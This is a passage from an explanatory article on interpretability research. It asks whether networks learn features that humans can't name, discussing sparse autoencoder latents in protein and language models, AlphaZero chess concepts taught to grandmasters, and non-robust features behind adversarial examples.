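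This small part has a large effect on the model's answers. When the model was prompted to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped its representation of that item for that of another. They split each representation into a part made from the lens directions, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

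The method selects directions for their effect on words, so some influence on reports is expected. The directions' effect on unspoken steps of reasoning is more informative. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping that direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time.

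Other tasks did not depend on these directions. After the model read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place even though the lens showed no numbers, because it was using the line's length in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Numbers appeared only when a question required the count.

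"Verbalizable" here means what the model is ready to output in words, not what people can describe. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several. Most sparse autoencoder latents also lie largely outside the part of the code space that the lens covers. Many of these latents respond to syntax or track position and format, and people can often describe them even if the model is not about to output words for them.

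## Are there features that have no name?

For some latents, nobody has found a satisfactory description. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Nobody has named the feature yet, although someone with the right knowledge could do so in a few words.
- No short label fits. People can understand the feature, but only from a long explanation or a set of examples.
- People couldn't grasp the feature under any description.

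A latent may also have no name because it doesn't match any feature of the network. Only a feature that humans can't understand would set a firm limit on interpretability. It is hard to show that such a feature exists, because when a search for a description fails, people may have looked in the wrong place.

### Proteins without annotations

Biology offers a useful test because people have already catalogued much of what a network might learn. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model trained to predict missing amino acids. The autoencoders expanded the 320 values in each layer to 10,240 latents. Simon and Zou compared these latents with 433 kinds of annotation in the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural motifs.

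They scored each match with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

One latent is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of hundreds of amino acids. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, so its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent was active on any amino acid in it, which raised this latent's recall and F1 to 1. So the number of latents without a match depends partly on the scoring rule.

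With a threshold of 0.5, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched an annotation, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 single neurons matched, covering up to 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds still tracked individual types of amino acid. Even in the trained model, the annotations accounted for less than 20 per cent of latents across layers.

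Many of the others may still be easy to describe. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions of 1,200 latents and use them to predict how strongly each latent would respond to new proteins. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a latent matched an annotation. One latent, for instance, responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that has a name but no Swiss-Prot annotation. The test was fairly lenient, since Claude predicted only the peak response in each protein. A description could score well if it only indicated the right family of proteins, without identifying the amino acids that matter.

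Latents that match a named feature can also reveal gaps in the database. Latent 939 responds to one amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it had no Nudix annotation. A second database, InterPro, confirmed that this protein contains the motif, so its original entry was incomplete.

Another latent belongs to a cluster with no Swiss-Prot match. It responds to bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins that activate it have no annotated binding sites. In one protein that has them, the sites are right next to the amino acids where the latent is active. Simon and Zou therefore proposed binding sites at the corresponding places in the unannotated proteins, but nobody has yet confirmed them.

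These results fit an incomplete catalogue better than they fit features that people can't understand. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying each motif takes slow laboratory work. But nobody has shown that most of the unmatched latents are real biological patterns, and some may be artefacts of the autoencoder.

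### Latents that are active too often

Some latents, called *dense* latents, are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. They are hard to label from examples, and many researchers suspected that they were defects of training. Some researchers added penalties to get rid of them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this suspicion on Gemma-2-2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the directions spanned by one autoencoder's dense latents from the model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. The model's activations therefore contain something that leads autoencoders to learn dense latents.

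Some of the functions they found are simple:

- Some latents track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence.
- Some in the early layers distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Near the output, some promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. These made up a fifth of the dense latents in layer 25.

One pair of latents was hard to interpret from either its inputs or its outputs. Both latents lie largely in directions that the output matrix U shrinks almost to zero, and latents of this kind tend to promote odd tokens that were rare in training. Yet removing the pair made the model's predictions more certain.

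The explanation involves the step before the output that rescales the final vector to a standard length. Suppose the standard length is 1 and U reads only the first coordinate. The vector (3, 0) rescales to (1, 0). Adding 4 in the direction that U ignores gives (3, 4), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8), so the value that U reads falls from 1 to 0.6. If the difference between two tokens' scores is four times this value, the probability of the more likely token falls from 98 to 92 per cent. Sun and colleagues found that removing the pair had much less effect when they held the scaling factor fixed. People can understand this feature, but a label such as "uncertainty" leaves out most of what it does.

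Other dense latents seem to change meaning from text to text. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, and its opposite was active on a search for a buyer. In another, one of the two was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with each latent and asked a judge model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge was unable to tell in 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71 per cent when they came from other texts.

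These latents may work a little like the word "it", which has a clear use but no fixed referent. If so, listing topics would never produce a label, although "whichever topic is current" might work as one. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the latents instead represent a general property that nobody has managed to interpret.

The researchers explained less than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. The autoencoder may also have learned the wrong axes, as it can when many features lie in the same plane. Until someone rules out these possibilities, the unexplained latents are weak evidence for features that people can't understand.

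### Chess ideas taught by example

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. It combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for directions in the network's code space that could explain the search's preferences. For a given position, let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the continuation that the search chose, and z⁻ₜ those at step t of a worse one. They looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

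v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The method also needs a margin or a similar condition to rule out the trivial solution v = 0. Reversing the inequality gives a concept that the chosen continuation avoids. The method needs no human labels. Comparing the choice with several worse continuations makes an accidental solution less likely.

Most of the resulting vectors were of little interest. To get more promising ones, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

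The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that illustrated each concept and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

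The second filter was novelty. They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions of the activations in each set. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt v more accurately than the same number of directions from grandmasters' games, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network, so the filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games, not that people lack it.

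Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
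| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, gains and losses this spread out give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone, but it is much less certain than a standard error of 0.12 would imply.

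Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The student network had a comparison group that learned from random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether they learned a concept or just learned to expect surprises.

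One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to name. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's new position weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen for long-term gain. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are both familiar ideas, but this combination was new to the player. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, which would also fit a lot of ordinary chess. Even so, one grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

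This is modest evidence that people can learn a concept from examples when no short description captures it. The study could not have found concepts that people can't grasp, because it selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network.

### Images with the wrong labels

The best-known candidates for features that people can't grasp come from *adversarial examples*, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these changes often alter patterns that help to classify ordinary images. Many researchers had thought the changes exploited accidents of training.

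For two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) over images x is positive. It is *robust* if this average stays positive after each image undergoes the most harmful small change allowed. A *non-robust* feature is useful but not robust.

A simple example shows how such a feature can exist. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs shifts each number by 0.005 in pictures of cats and by the opposite amount in pictures of dogs. Random variation in each number, with a standard deviation of 0.2, hides the pattern. But if one multiplies each number by its sign and adds the results, the pattern contributes 15.4 for cats and −15.4 for dogs, while the random variation has a standard deviation of only 11.1. The total identifies the animal correctly about 92 per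 cent of the time. Changing every number in a cat picture by 0.01 against the pattern changes the pattern's contribution from 15.4 to −15.4, the value for a dog.

To test whether real images contain features like this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took a picture, such as one of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat". They changed the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". In one version of the set, they chose the new class at random. In another, they followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become cats. They then trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on normal images with correct labels:

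| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a classifier that learned from the visible animals would label every normal image of a dog as a cat. To do well on normal images, the classifier had to learn from the tiny changes.

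Ilyas and colleagues discuss several objections. Gabriel Goh showed that when the new classes are random, a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features that the changes also altered slightly. This can't explain the results for the fixed rule, in which robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that, under the formal definitions, a useful non-robust feature could just be a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that classifiers trained on such mixtures would not have done well on normal images. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a classifier can't learn anything useful, so useful non-robust features don't explain all adversarial examples.

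Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that people don't notice these features when they look at the pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight is limited or because they can't grasp patterns spread over a whole image. It also reports that people who had to guess a computer's labels for adversarial images did better than chance on most of the images.

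People can sometimes understand a feature they can't see. They can't see ultraviolet markings on flowers, for example, but they can photograph, describe and name them. Likewise, nobody could see the pattern of 3,072 signs in a noisy photograph, but the rule for using it takes one sentence to state. The list of signs is much longer, and nobody could apply it by eye. It is still unknown whether people could understand the non-robust features of a real classifier in this way, because the experiment shows that these features are useful but doesn't identify any of them.

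### Coining a word

If no existing word fits a feature, people can invent one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) recommends new words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

Adding a word to a language model requires only one extra embedding, which in Gemma-2-2B would have 2,304 numbers. One can keep all the other weights fixed and train this embedding on prompts that contain the new word, paired with responses that have the intended property. If training works, the word should have the same effect in prompts the model has not seen.

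Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the idea with one new word that controls the length of a response and another that makes repeated responses more varied. Both properties already have ordinary names, so the experiments show that people can control a model more precisely with new words, but not that people can learn a machine's concept this way.

A word can also work without anyone knowing what it means. "Latent 6510" is already a unique name, and giving each of the 101 "plural nouns" latents its own invented word would remove the ambiguity without explaining any of them. One check is to replace the new word with a plain English definition and see whether the responses stay the same. If they do, the old vocabulary was sufficient. If no definition works, people could study examples of the word's use and try to predict its effect in new cases, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

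### The same world and different needs

There is good reason to expect networks to learn concepts that people already have. A feature helps a network if it tracks something that matters for the task, and people have usually named such things because they matter. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that regression could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play. ESM-2 learned from sequences alone, yet some of its latents match binding sites that biologists had already described. The partial match between the code spaces of vision and language models also fits this view.

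The opposing argument is that training rewards accurate outputs, whether or not the features that produce them have names. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, to a classifier, a tail or an ear is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. Human vocabulary also reflects what people can see, remember and explain to each other, whereas a network can add up thousands of faint signals that no person would notice. Some network features probably match human concepts because both come from the same world, but fewer should match where a network has different inputs or can do calculations that people can't.

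Chess provides some evidence for this too. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the lower accuracy alone doesn't establish that. A deeper layer may have dropped information it no longer needs for choosing a move, or may encode the same concept in a form that their methods miss. A layer could also score highly on every such test and still contain many unnamed features, because the tests cover only concepts that someone has already named.
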